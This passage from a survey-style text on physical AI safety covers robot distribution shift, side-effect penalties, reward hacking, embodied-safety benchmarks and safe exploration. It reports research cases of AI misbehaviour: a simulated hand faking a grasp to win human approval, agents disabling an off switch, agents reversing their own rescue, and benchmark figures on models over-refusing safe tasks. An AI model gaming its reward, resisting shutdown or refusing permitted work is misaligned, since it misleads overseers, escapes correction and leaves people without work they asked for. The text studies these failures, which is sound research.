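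Accuracy on one set of farms can be a poor guide to accuracy on another. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes a detector that finds heads of wheat in photographs. When trained only on images of European fields, it scored about 50% on fields in North America and Australia. A version whose training images included some from those regions scored about 63% on the same fields. The regions differed in wheat variety, growth stage, soil and lighting. Missed heads of wheat don't injure anyone, and the size of the gap between the two scores can't be carried over to detectors of people.

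### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models start from networks trained on enormous numbers of images and sentences, but two tests from October 2025 suggest that this background knowledge did not reliably carry over into movement. Both tests modify LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. In the standard version, a model trains on demonstrations and then attempts the same tasks with the objects in nearly the same places.

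In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven things: object layout, camera angle, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. The models' success rate fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and changes to camera angle and starting position reduced it most. Changes of wording had little effect, but further tests found that the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether.

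*LIBERO-PRO*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), points to memorisation as the reason. Models that scored above 90% on the standard tasks fell to zero when the researchers made larger changes to the objects, positions, instructions or surroundings. Some made the same grasping motion even after the researchers swapped the target for an unrelated object or replaced the instruction with garbled text.

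These arms were simulated, and models released since then may cope better with changes, so the percentages don't predict how robots will perform in a warehouse in late 2026. The more lasting lesson is that a high success rate can come from repeating a memorised movement, which a tester can detect only by changing the scene. A worker also can't redirect a robot that has learned to ignore its instructions by speaking to it.

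### Scores that flag unfamiliar input

One remedy is to have the machine detect unfamiliar scenes and slow down, stop or ask for help. The simplest measure of familiarity is the probability the network gives its top answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) found that this probability tends to be lower for errors and unfamiliar images than for correct answers, though it is still high for many wrong answers. Engineers can also train several networks and measure how much they disagree, or measure how far an input lies from the training examples.

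Each method produces a number, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the machine reacts. Suppose that 100 scenes in a million are truly unfamiliar, and that one detector can run at either of two settings:

| Setting | Unfamiliar scenes caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: flags 1% of familiar scenes | 90 | 10 | 9,999 |
| Tolerant: flags 0.01% of familiar scenes | 50 | 50 | 100 |

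These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Because unfamiliar scenes are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms at the sensitive setting. In this example, more than 99 in every 100 alarms are false. If 3,000 cars each assessed one scene a minute, that setting would generate about 1,800 alarms an hour, and Waymo's 70 or so remote staff would each get one every two or three minutes. The tolerant setting would cut the total to about 27 an hour but miss half of the unfamiliar scenes. Alarms also bunch together because a storm or power cut affects many cars at once, as the confirmation requests did during the San Francisco blackout.

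The right threshold depends on what the machine does after an alarm. A warehouse robot that halts for a few seconds loses little, so it can use a sensitive setting, but a car that brakes sharply on a freeway after a false alarm may cause a crash.

A flag for unfamiliar images would probably have done little to prevent the original school-bus fault, because the buses, lights and stop arms were all familiar. It also cannot guarantee that the machine will get a good answer when it requests one. An enemy can also design an input to look familiar and so avoid the flag.

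### What simulation, restrictions and fleet data leave out

Simulation lets engineers rehearse a rare event thousands of times without hurting anyone, but they have to think of the event first, and the simulated road users must behave realistically. Staged tests have the same limit. A test with seven buses in a parking lot can show whether a car recognises different models and light patterns, but not whether a remote worker will misjudge a video feed on a busy street a few weeks later.

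Limiting a vehicle's operating conditions works even if nobody understands the fault, which is why Waymo could do it for floods within a day. The limits need a boundary that someone can check in advance, and school hours are a much better one than cloudbursts. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused the request, which would have prevented most encounters with school buses but cut service by about eight hours a day.

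Fleet data covers events that no engineer imagined, but only after a car has met them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare hazard, and each turns up on average once in 100 million miles. A fleet that has driven 200 million miles has met each kind twice on average. If the encounters are independent, the chance that the fleet has never met a given kind is *e*⁻², or 13.5%. About 135 kinds remain unseen, and the fleet will meet one of them roughly every 740,000 miles. Correcting the system's response to every hazard the fleet has met won't help with those 135 unless the corrections generalise.

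A fix for one unfamiliar condition often does not carry over to similar ones. According to the recall report, Waymo's school-bus remedy changed one priority for one type of vehicle showing one set of signals. The recall over police hand signals that Rivers reported came a year later. The outward behaviour is similar, although the cause may not be. The other recall that month, over closed freeway lanes, followed a July recall over freeway construction zones, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

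Retraining on examples of a failure changes the network's outputs for inputs that it already represents as similar, which may not be the ones a person would call similar. To a driver, a stop arm, an officer's raised palm and a flagger's sign all mean "stay where you are", but a network may represent them as three unrelated patterns, and engineers then have to train it on each one. Retraining can also change outputs for other inputs, as the August 2025 release did, so engineers need to repeat the old tests after each correction as well as run the new one.

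## Goals and instructions that leave out what matters

A machine can also do harm in familiar conditions if its goal omits something people care about. Training and planning software search for the action with the highest score, and anything missing from the score is given no weight.

A robot might earn 10 points for carrying a box across a room and lose 0.1 points for each second it moves. The direct route takes 8 seconds but knocks over a vase, and the route around the vase takes 12. The direct route scores 9.2 points and the detour 8.8, so the robot breaks the vase to gain 0.4 points. It would do the same if the vase were priceless, because breaking the vase doesn't lower its score.

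Engineers could deduct points for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could also short-circuit sockets, scrape walls or damage countless other things in the room. The designer means something closer to "carry the box, subject to common sense". Amodei and colleagues expect unplanned changes to be harmful on average, since people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A goal can also leave out harm to people, as when a warehouse system maximises parcels per hour without accounting for the strain on workers who have to keep up with it.

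### Deducting points for change

One general remedy is to deduct points for changing the world, whatever the change happens to be:

*score = reward − λ × distance from a baseline state*

The baseline is a reference state, such as the room before the robot started. The distance measures how much the room now differs from the baseline, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily that difference counts. Suppose moving the box adds 0.5 to the distance, breaking the vase adds 1, and the deduction applies once, at the end.

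| λ | Through the vase | Around the vase | Standing still | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 1 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 0 | Takes the detour |
| 20 | −20.8 | −1.2 | 0 | Nothing |

Any λ between 0.4 and 17.6 works here. In practice, engineers would have to choose λ without knowing which side effects will occur or how large a distance each will produce.

Deducting reward for irreversible actions is more flexible than banning them. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of a robot making an omelette, which a ban would prevent because the robot has to break eggs. With a deduction, the robot would still make the omelette, because the reward is larger than the deduction for the eggs, but it would not break a vase just to save a few seconds of walking.

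### Why "do nothing" is a poor baseline

If the baseline is the room as it was at the start, the robot loses points for changes that people make, and it can score higher by preventing them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, a grid of a few squares in which a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer. The simulated robot only had to reach a certain square. Under two of the three distance measures they tried, it took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would have been irreversible.

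The obvious correction is to compare the room with what it would have become if the robot had done nothing all along. This removes the incentive to interfere but can give the robot an incentive to undo its own work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a change and the agent kept losing points for it. With some of the distance measures, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

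Krakovna and colleagues therefore used a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that step only. The robot then loses points for each change once, when it causes the change. In their tests, this prevented both kinds of behaviour.

The stepwise baseline still depends on what counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the robot off for a step. That is harmless if the robot is standing on an office carpet, but if it is holding a 20 kg box above the vase, its arm may go slack and drop the box. The vase then breaks in the baseline too, so the robot loses no points for smashing it. If the measure counts every difference from the baseline, the robot also loses points for carrying the box safely past, because the vase is still intact.

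Using inaction as the baseline for a side-effect penalty is also a problem for a moving car. On a winding road, a car that does nothing for a few seconds crashes, so almost any lesser damage would go unpenalized. Amodei and colleagues suggest using safe but inefficient behavior as the baseline instead. For a car this might be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. The penalty was meant to spare engineers from specifying what is safe in each task, but with heavy or fast machines they have to do so anyway.

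### Counting lost options

The distance from the baseline state also needs a definition. An early measure was whether the robot could still return to that state. This gave any irreversible action the maximum penalty, so a robot that had broken one vase received no further penalty for breaking a hundred more.

Relative reachability, a measure Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts how many states the robot can no longer reach. Two vases, each either intact or broken, make four possible states. With both intact, the robot can reach all four. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, a loss of half, and after it breaks both, it can reach only one, a loss of three quarters. Breaking the second vase therefore adds to the penalty, though less than breaking the first did.

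In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measured side effects using goals instead of states. Their measure, attainable utility, starts from a list of other goals the robot might have had. For each goal, it compares the best score the robot could still achieve after an action with the best score after doing nothing, then adds up the differences. Spilling paint, for instance, lowers the attainable score for every goal that involves a clean floor. The goals on the list need not resemble what the designers want. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent cautious.

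Attainable utility counts gains as well as losses in a robot's ability to pursue various goals, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. A robot that hides in the factory to avoid being shut down keeps that ability, so a measure of losses alone would not penalise hiding. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed that agents disabled the off switch under some versions that counted only losses. However, counting gains also discourages useful changes, and it did not always prevent agents from disabling the switch. An agent using the simplest version that Turner and colleagues tested, which looked only one step ahead, still did so.

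Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence itself. This might stop a cleaning robot from taking a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if the robot had no use for the water there. But the standard measure of influence is based on the precision of control rather than its consequences. A button that cuts off power to a million homes would count as very little influence, because it offers only a single yes-or-no choice.

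None of these measures is ready for a real robot. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, and an arm with six joints and 100 positions per joint has a trillion poses, even without counting the objects in the room. Researchers still build on the idea. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, builds on the attainable-utility penalty. So far, the idea has mainly been useful for showing that many apparently sensible definitions of "don't disturb anything" reward strange behaviour.

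### Reward hacking and the robot hand

Side effects come from what the score omits, while reward hacking comes from a gap between the score and the result it is supposed to measure. The best-known robotic example is from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgements instead of a handwritten reward. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

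In one task, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The human judges approved, so training reinforced the movement. The judges saw a flat image, and a false grasp was easier to learn than a real one, so this could happen without any intention to deceive. The researchers addressed the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

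Physical tasks are particularly open to this because a robot's reward usually reaches it through sensors. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns points according to how much bleach it uses, since bleach use and cleanliness normally go together. But the robot can earn the same points by pouring bleach down the drain. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target. Capping the reward does not stop a robot from covering its camera. Using several measures is more promising. A second camera to one side would have exposed the false grasp, although some behaviour may fool every measure at once.

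These are research cases and thought experiments. The other examples from Amodei and colleagues and Turner and colleagues involve video games, online advertising and a circuit that was supposed to keep time but evolved into a radio picking up a nearby computer's signal, and none is a robot in commercial use. Both papers are too old to be good evidence about today's robots. An operator might also record such a case as a sensor fault or a failed grasp, particularly if the robot reports its own success rate.

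### From instruction to plan to movement

Newer robots often follow instructions in ordinary language instead of a reward function that designers write for each task. A model trained on vast amounts of text and images infers the details that the user leaves out. An instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" omits far more than a reward function does, because the speaker relies on the listener's common sense.

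The work may be split between two kinds of model, and Google DeepMind published one of each on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a vision-language model that takes in text, images, video and sound and produces text, such as a list of steps. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes a vision-language-action model that runs on local devices and handles objects.

Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. An ordinary instruction could lead to this. Suppose a parent at the stove tells the robot, "Give her what she's pointing at," while the child is pointing at a kitchen knife.

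1. The robot interprets the instruction correctly: "her" is the child, and the object is the knife.
2. It makes a workable plan, which is to pick up the knife, carry it to the child, hold it within reach and let go.
3. It carries out the movement well. The grip is firm, the arm moves slowly and nothing collides with anything.

Each step would pass a test on its own. The harm comes from combining a blade and a toddler, and preventing it takes a constraint that nobody stated. A rule to stop whenever someone comes near would be too broad, because a robot that always followed it could not hand anything to anyone. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company's models are designed to stop work when people enter their operating area, though this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

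*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of problem semantic safety. It covers common-sense constraints too numerous to list, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Text or images in the surroundings can also alter the behaviour of these robots, because they respond to what they read and see.

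### ASIMOV: recognising a dangerous instruction

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether models recognise such constraints. They started with photographs taken by robots and people doing household and office tasks. One model proposed a hazardous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and another edited the picture. The first model then wrote both harmless and harmful instructions for the scene. Other questions came from injury reports collected by about 100 American hospitals, and a third group posed ethical dilemmas. The model under test decided whether each instruction was undesirable, and the researchers compared its answers with human judgements.

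On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo each agreed with people about 90% of the time. Across the whole benchmark, Gemini scored 83.6%. The researchers then started its prompt with a "constitution", a list of written rules that Gemini had generated from the hazardous scenes. The best constitution raised the score to 87.7%.

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% averages two conditions. In the second, a prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but to obey any constitution it had. The constitution raised agreement from 33.6% to 80.9% in that condition, so the rules helped far more with a corrupted model than with a sound one. The rules also caused errors. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its rules protected fragile items.

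*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version, which added video and the limits of the robot's body. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92% of the time on average. On video, GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower and Claude's was 27 points lower. When the models had to mark the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, Gemini was off by about 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for someone walking briskly to cover about a metre.

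Results were worst on physical limits. A model might be told that its robot could not lift more than 20 kg, and then have to point to the objects it could safely pick up. The models broke the stated limits in 39% to 75% of cases. Smaller models, which robots need for quick decisions, generally did worse than large ones. All the models improved when they had more computing time before answering, but a moving robot may not have that time.

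### IS-Bench: staying safe through a whole task

Recognising a dangerous instruction is a different skill from carrying out an innocent one safely. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the second skill in a simulated home, using 161 scenarios containing 388 hazards. A model received camera views, chose one action at a time from 18 basic skills, and saw the result before choosing the next.

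Some hazards appeared only during a task. A robot told to put an apple on a plate might open the cupboard and find the plate dirty. It then had to clean the plate before putting the apple on it. Cleaning it afterwards counted as unsafe, even though the final scene looked the same. Other safety requirements applied after an action, such as turning off the stove once the food was cooked.

Lu and colleagues first gave each model a general reminder to consider hazards, then told it to list the hazards and plan around them. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four models completed and the percentage they completed without breaking any safety condition.

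| Model | Completed, general reminder | Completed safely, general reminder | Completed, hazards listed first | Completed safely, hazards listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 33.8 | 53.8 | 33.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 38.8 | 56.3 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5 | 33.8 | 67.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 52.5 |

For GPT-4o, listing hazards cut unsafe completions from 47.5% of tasks to 20%, but safe completions did not increase. On balance, tasks the model had completed unsafely became tasks it failed to complete. That may be worthwhile if it prevents a kitchen fire, but it makes the robot less useful for cooking. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost few completed tasks and gained ten percentage points in safe completions, so how many completed tasks are lost varies considerably between models.

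In a third test, the researchers told the models which safety conditions to meet. GPT-4o then met 91% of the conditions that came up and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 92%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is noticing hazards, since the better models can usually deal with hazards once told about them. Even so, GPT-4o completed only 67.5% of tasks safely, and no other model did better. This is partly because a task can contain more than one hazard. A model that handles each hazard correctly 91% of the time will get through a task with two hazards only 83% of the time.

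### CAPSafe: longer tasks with more hazards

This calculation gives much worse results for longer tasks. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on 243 household tasks that averaged about 20 steps and 12 potential hazards each. The models worked from complete written descriptions, so they could not fail by overlooking something in an image. They wrote the whole plan in advance, and a text simulator then carried it out, checking each action.

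In a companion test of single actions, Qwen3-32B, an open model, recognised 92% of the unsafe ones. Yet only 51% of its plans were free of hazards, even with safety examples, guidelines and a chance to revise. Farag and colleagues interpret this as a failure to apply knowledge over a long sequence. That may not be the whole explanation, because a model that caught 92% of hazards independently would catch 12 in a row only about 36% of the time. Qwen's plans were therefore no worse than its single-action score would suggest.

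Gemini 3 Pro is better evidence for their interpretation. It recognised 99% of unsafe single actions, which by the same calculation should give about 91% hazard-free plans, but only 37% of its plans were hazard-free when the prompt contained no safety advice. Examples, guidelines and a revision raised the figure to 85%. The model had the relevant knowledge but applied it consistently only when prompted.

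Each model had to look for hazards and rewrite its plan before carrying it out. This revision again lowered completion rates for some models. GPT-5 mini's completion rate fell from 80% to 61%, and its safe completions fell from 53% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate fell only from 82% to 79%, and its safe completions rose from 54% to 64%.

### Do better language models solve the problem?

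There is a good case that language models largely solve the problem of unstated constraints. Engineers could not list everything a robot should avoid damaging, such as a vase in its path. A model trained on millions of accounts of ordinary life can supply constraints that no engineer wrote down, such as keeping knives away from toddlers. Stronger models also tend to lose less performance when asked to be careful. On this view, unstated constraints were mainly a problem for systems that began with no knowledge of the world, and the remaining errors will decrease as models improve.

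The newest test, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), supports part of this. It gave models 1,092 tasks based on a single image and 540 based on a short sequence of images of a robot at work. The model had to choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question, go ahead with precautions, recover from a failure, or call a human. It also had to identify the hazard and propose a suitable next action. An answer counted only if every part was right. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on the single-image tasks and 61.5% on the sequences, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%. Both almost never agreed to a harmful request.

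Of every 100 sequences that called for precautions, Claude chose the wrong type of response in 31, misidentified the hazard in 5 and proposed inadequate handling in 13, which left 51 fully correct. When Claude chose the right type of response and identified the right hazard, its proposed handling was still inadequate 20% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-6 Astra. An answer could pass this part with only half of the expected precautions, provided the next action was sound. A model can thus recognise that a blade is pointing at the person receiving it and still propose a handover that leaves it pointing that way.

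Excessive caution was also common. Claude did not go ahead with 49% of the safe single-image tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did not with 42%. When Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, its overall score rose, but it restricted 72% of the safe tasks in the sequences. It also called for a human in 56% of the cases where it could have recovered by itself, compared with 7% before training. A fleet of such robots would send its remote staff many unnecessary requests, and owners who tire of refusals may try to turn the caution off.

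These percentages are not accident rates, because the test designers filled their scenes with hazards, and a real kitchen rarely has 12 in one task. But the simulations also left out some of the difficulty. CAPSafe provided perfect descriptions, EmbodiSafety used generated images, and IS-Bench had no people moving around. The benchmarks differ too much to show a trend between 2025 and 2026.

On this evidence, better language models have gone a long way towards solving the problem of inferring what people would have said if they had thought of it. They are less reliable at turning that inference into the right movement at the right moment, with a particular robot's grip and strength. This weakness matters more as robots' physical reach grows, because a robot can describe a danger correctly and still injure the person in front of it.

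One response is to have a separate model check the robot's actions. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a small model that examines a proposed action, identifies any hazard and explains it to the planner. It performed about as well as much larger commercial models, so it could suit machines with limited computing power. But it is also a learned system and can miss the same hazards as the planner, unlike a fixed external limit on speed or force.

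*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in physical AI, concludes that robots doing specialised work need knowledge specific to their field as well as general common sense. Most people know not to give a toddler a knife, but far fewer know which chemicals must not be stored on the same shelf in a particular warehouse, or which corner of a field turns soft after rain. A model can't learn such facts from general text if nobody has written them down.

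## Learning by trial and error on machines that can do damage

A tractor could learn which corner of a field turns soft after rain by driving into it. Reinforcement learning works this way because a reward gives direct information only about what the machine did, not about what it could have done instead.

Suppose a robot that pushes plugs straight into sockets succeeds 70% of the time. A slight wiggle might raise this to 95%, but the robot can only find that out through exploration, which means trying new movements, and some of those may bend the pins. One common method of exploration makes the machine act at random for a fixed share of its decisions. If it makes ten decisions a second and 5% are random, it takes a random action every two seconds on average.

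Amodei and colleagues point out that the worst result in an Atari game is a lower score or a lost life. But a random turn of the steering wheel on a freeway can kill several people, and a random swing of a robot's arm can break a worker's jaw. More sophisticated exploration may be even more dangerous, because it follows one plan for longer, and a consistently bad plan can do more harm than random movements.

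### Limits on expected cost

Deducting points for damage rarely guarantees that a robot will avoid it, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Suppose a robot loses 100 points for a collision, and a shortcut gains it 5 points but has a one-in-50 chance of a collision. The shortcut is still worth 3 points on average, so the robot takes it.

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps reward and cost separate:

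*maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d*

Here *d* is the highest average cost the designers will accept, however high the reward. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles for a self-driving car.

According to *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), the standard methods all limit an average. A policy can therefore comply by "balancing rare, catastrophic failures against a large number of safe runs", as *SteinGate* (2026) puts it. For example, two warehouse robots might each make 10,000 trips. The first scuffs a box on every trip, for a penalty of 1 point each time. The second does no damage on 9,999 trips but crushes a worker's foot on one, for a penalty of 10,000 points. Both average 1 point per trip, so both would meet the same limit.

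| Limit | Robot that scuffs boxes | Robot that crushes a foot |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per trip: at most 1 | 1, allowed | 1, allowed |
| Average over the worst 1% of trips: at most 5 | 1, allowed | 100, forbidden |
| Cost at any single step: at most 2 | 1, allowed | 10,000, forbidden |

Engineers call the average over the worst cases conditional value at risk. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) applies it to mobile robots. This measure still permits a catastrophe if it is rare enough. If the second robot crushed a foot once in a million trips, its average over the worst 1% would be only 1 point.

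In theory, a limit on every single step rules out even that, but training methods can only approximate such a limit. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), for example, aims for guarantees on the expected size of the violation at each step, which is again an average. All three limits also depend on a good estimate of the harm. If the second robot made only 1,000 trips during training, it would have a 90% chance of never crushing a foot, in which case it would appear to satisfy every limit in the table.

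Many methods also guarantee the limit only for the finished policy, although the robot can do damage at any point in training. Held and colleagues wanted the limit to hold after every update. They reasoned that expected damage can't exceed the chance that the robot breaks a safety rule multiplied by the most damage it could then do. Their robot arm therefore starts with very little force and earns more by behaving safely:

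*force limit = damage budget ÷ predicted rate of unsafe behaviour*

With a damage budget of 0.05, on a scale where full force counts as 1, a robot arm predicted to be unsafe half the time may use 10% of its full force. Once the predicted rate of unsafe behavior falls to 5%, the arm may use full force. The prediction includes a margin in case the next update makes the arm less safe. Held and colleagues assumed that damage rises in proportion to force. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a limit on its speed would need a different formula.

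### Simulation and the gap to reality

A robot can fail harmlessly in simulation, but it learns the simulator's physics, including the errors. In early experiments for *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot built for reinforcement learning research, some policies exploited those errors and earned high rewards with movements that the physical robot couldn't reproduce. Learning on the hardware avoided this problem, but the robot gradually wore holes in its feet.

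Contact between objects is particularly hard to simulate. According to *Models Matter* (Voigt and Haddadin, 2026), even the best contact simulators treat objects as rigid, so they can't reproduce how a plastic clip bends or how friction varies from one socket to the next.

Most simulators also don't register damage. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives every simulated object a health score that falls with excessive force, heat or contact with liquid. In its tests, GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, which an ordinary simulator would have recorded as successes. It did so without damaging anything in only 4% of attempts.

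Balaji and colleagues then removed the damaging examples from a set of human demonstrations, trained a policy on the rest and transferred it to a real arm. The arm shelved a cereal box near fragile objects and poured water near a laptop. It behaved unsafely in 15% of trials, compared with 75% under a policy trained on demonstrations collected without damage readings, and the two policies completed about as many tasks. Each policy had only 20 trials, but the difference is large. The scores cover damage to objects and the robot, not injury to people, and someone has to set each object's tolerances by hand.

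Some research on safer exploration has been tested only in simulation. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a way to reduce simulated robots' falls during training and cautions that real robots would still need emergency stops and human supervision.

### Demonstrations and corrections

A robot that copies people doesn't need to explore much, but it can end up in situations those people never showed it. A small error puts the gripper out of place, which makes the next error more likely. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), robots trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in 36% of attempts on average across five tabletop tasks. After people had also corrected them during real trials, they succeeded in 81%.

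Robots can also learn bad habits from demonstrations. Balaji and colleagues trained one simulated robot on an unfiltered mixture of demonstrations, and it wiped a countertop successfully every time but avoided damage in only 35% of attempts.

An operator can correct a robot by watching it and taking over when it goes wrong. Amodei and colleagues warned that a machine may explore too often or too quickly for anyone to check. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) add that taking over disrupts the task, that the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes. This works for an arm folding shirts because the operator has time to step in and a late correction does little harm.

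### Silent testing

Developers can also run new software without letting it act. In silent testing, often called shadow mode, the new version receives live sensor data and computes decisions while a human driver or an older version controls the vehicle. Engineers then review the moments when the new version would have acted differently.

Running new software silently while the older software drives the car can reveal a single wrong decision. If the faulty Waymo release of August 2025 had been tested this way, it would sometimes have chosen to drive on while the older software kept the car stopped behind a school bus. Engineers could have spotted the disagreement if the test cars had met enough school buses and somebody had reviewed the right recordings.

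Silent testing is much less useful when other people react to what the machine does. Suppose the new software would have braked to let a truck merge, but the driver kept going. The recording shows only how the truck responded to a car that didn't brake, so it can't show whether braking would have let the truck in smoothly or caused a rear-end crash. The method suits robot arms even less, because almost every movement changes what the arm has to do next.

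### Experiments on real robots

Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, trained a vision-language-action model on real robots in rounds of attempts, each followed by retraining. Training for cardboard box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with expert corrections. The number of boxes finished per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. About 90% of attempts at folding and labelling a box then succeeded within the ten-minute limit. Two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, without corrections, raised the success rate for folding T-shirts and shorts above 90%. A version trained to make espresso ran for 13 hours straight. In the scored espresso tests, an attempt failed if the robot spilled the coffee or dropped the filter holder. People still had to judge attempts and reset the scene.

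Other groups have since used larger fleets. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 robots practised eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea, for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. People intervened when necessary. The robots finished with an average score of 0.95 out of 1, with partial credit on the longer tasks.

In the largest run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 96 robots spent a day packing phones into boxes. They made 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours, while staff monitored safety, labelled the results and reset the tables but gave no corrections. In tests on two robots that had not taken part, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The run had 30 faults, 9 of them in the robots' hardware and most of the others in computers or networks. If the failure rate during training stayed between its initial and final values, roughly 160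 to 2,000 attempts failed. That many failures is acceptable when the usual result is a charger in the wrong slot, but no warehouse would accept it from forklifts.

Over two years, Voigt and Haddadin had robot arms learn 22 insertion tasks with items such as keys, sockets and USB plugs, and counted the objects that were damaged. When they rescaled the range of forces that the learning software could command, its average success rate rose from 7.5% to 27%, but one of the two learning algorithms damaged 26 objects and the other 31. The next setting was so destructive that they didn't run it on every task.

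Their own method learned all 22 tasks, in under an hour each, with no more than normal wear. It started with a model of the stages of an insertion and of how the arm should yield on contact, so it only had to learn the remaining settings. The yielding limited the force whatever settings it tried. This suggests that engineers can make exploration safer by building in some of what the machine would otherwise have to discover. But they have to understand the task well enough to do this, which is much easier for inserting a plug than for driving through a city.

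### Software updates as trials on the public

Most machines in commercial use don't learn while they operate. Held and colleagues warned that a car adjusting its own software as it drove might suddenly steer into a pedestrian. Waymo avoids this by exploring in simulation, retraining centrally and keeping the software fixed between releases. Safe exploration in the strict sense is therefore mainly a problem for laboratories and training sites, where staff can keep people away. It will matter more in warehouses and shops if robots there start learning on the job.

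There is a good case for calling a software update a trial on the public, though it depends on how "trial" is defined. Physical Intelligence's robots also ran fixed software within each round. They collected experience, the company retrained the model, and the robots tried the new version. A robotaxi fleet follows the same cycle among strangers. Pedestrians have not agreed to take part, but their reactions become data for the next version.

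Retraining can also make a machine worse. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training on the experience of only eight robots lowered the success rate on two tasks, possibly because the robots had not gathered enough varied successes. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault. Wang and colleagues sent new software to their robots every 50 training steps. Updating a road fleet that often would leave almost no time for a safety review.

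The case against treating the release of an update as exploration is that exploration means deliberately trying actions that look worse than the best known one, or whose results are unclear, in order to learn. A company releases an update because simulation and review suggest that it is better. Holding it back also leaves people exposed to faults the company already knows how to fix. If any change with uncertain effects counted as a trial, a new car model or a repainted junction would count too.

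Although the objection is right about the company's intentions, they don't change the risk to pedestrians. It is reasonable to treat the first weeks of an update as a trial by starting with a few vehicles, counting incidents and being ready to reverse the update.

Suppose 3,000 cars each drive 200 miles a day, and an update causes an average of one incident every 600,000 miles. If the whole fleet receives the update at once, the first incident comes after about a day. If engineers then need a week to find the cause and withdraw the update, there will be about seven more. If only 30 cars receive it, there will probably be no more incidents during that week, but the first will take about 100 days to appear. A company that tested the update on those 30 cars for two weeks before releasing it to the whole fleet would have an 87% chance of seeing no incidents and missing the fault.

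## Human supervision when there is little time to step in

When testing misses a fault, a person watching the machine may be the last protection against it. That person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, all before the machine hits something.

### The time budget

The time available for all four steps is:

*time for the person = (distance to the hazard − stopping distance) ÷ speed*

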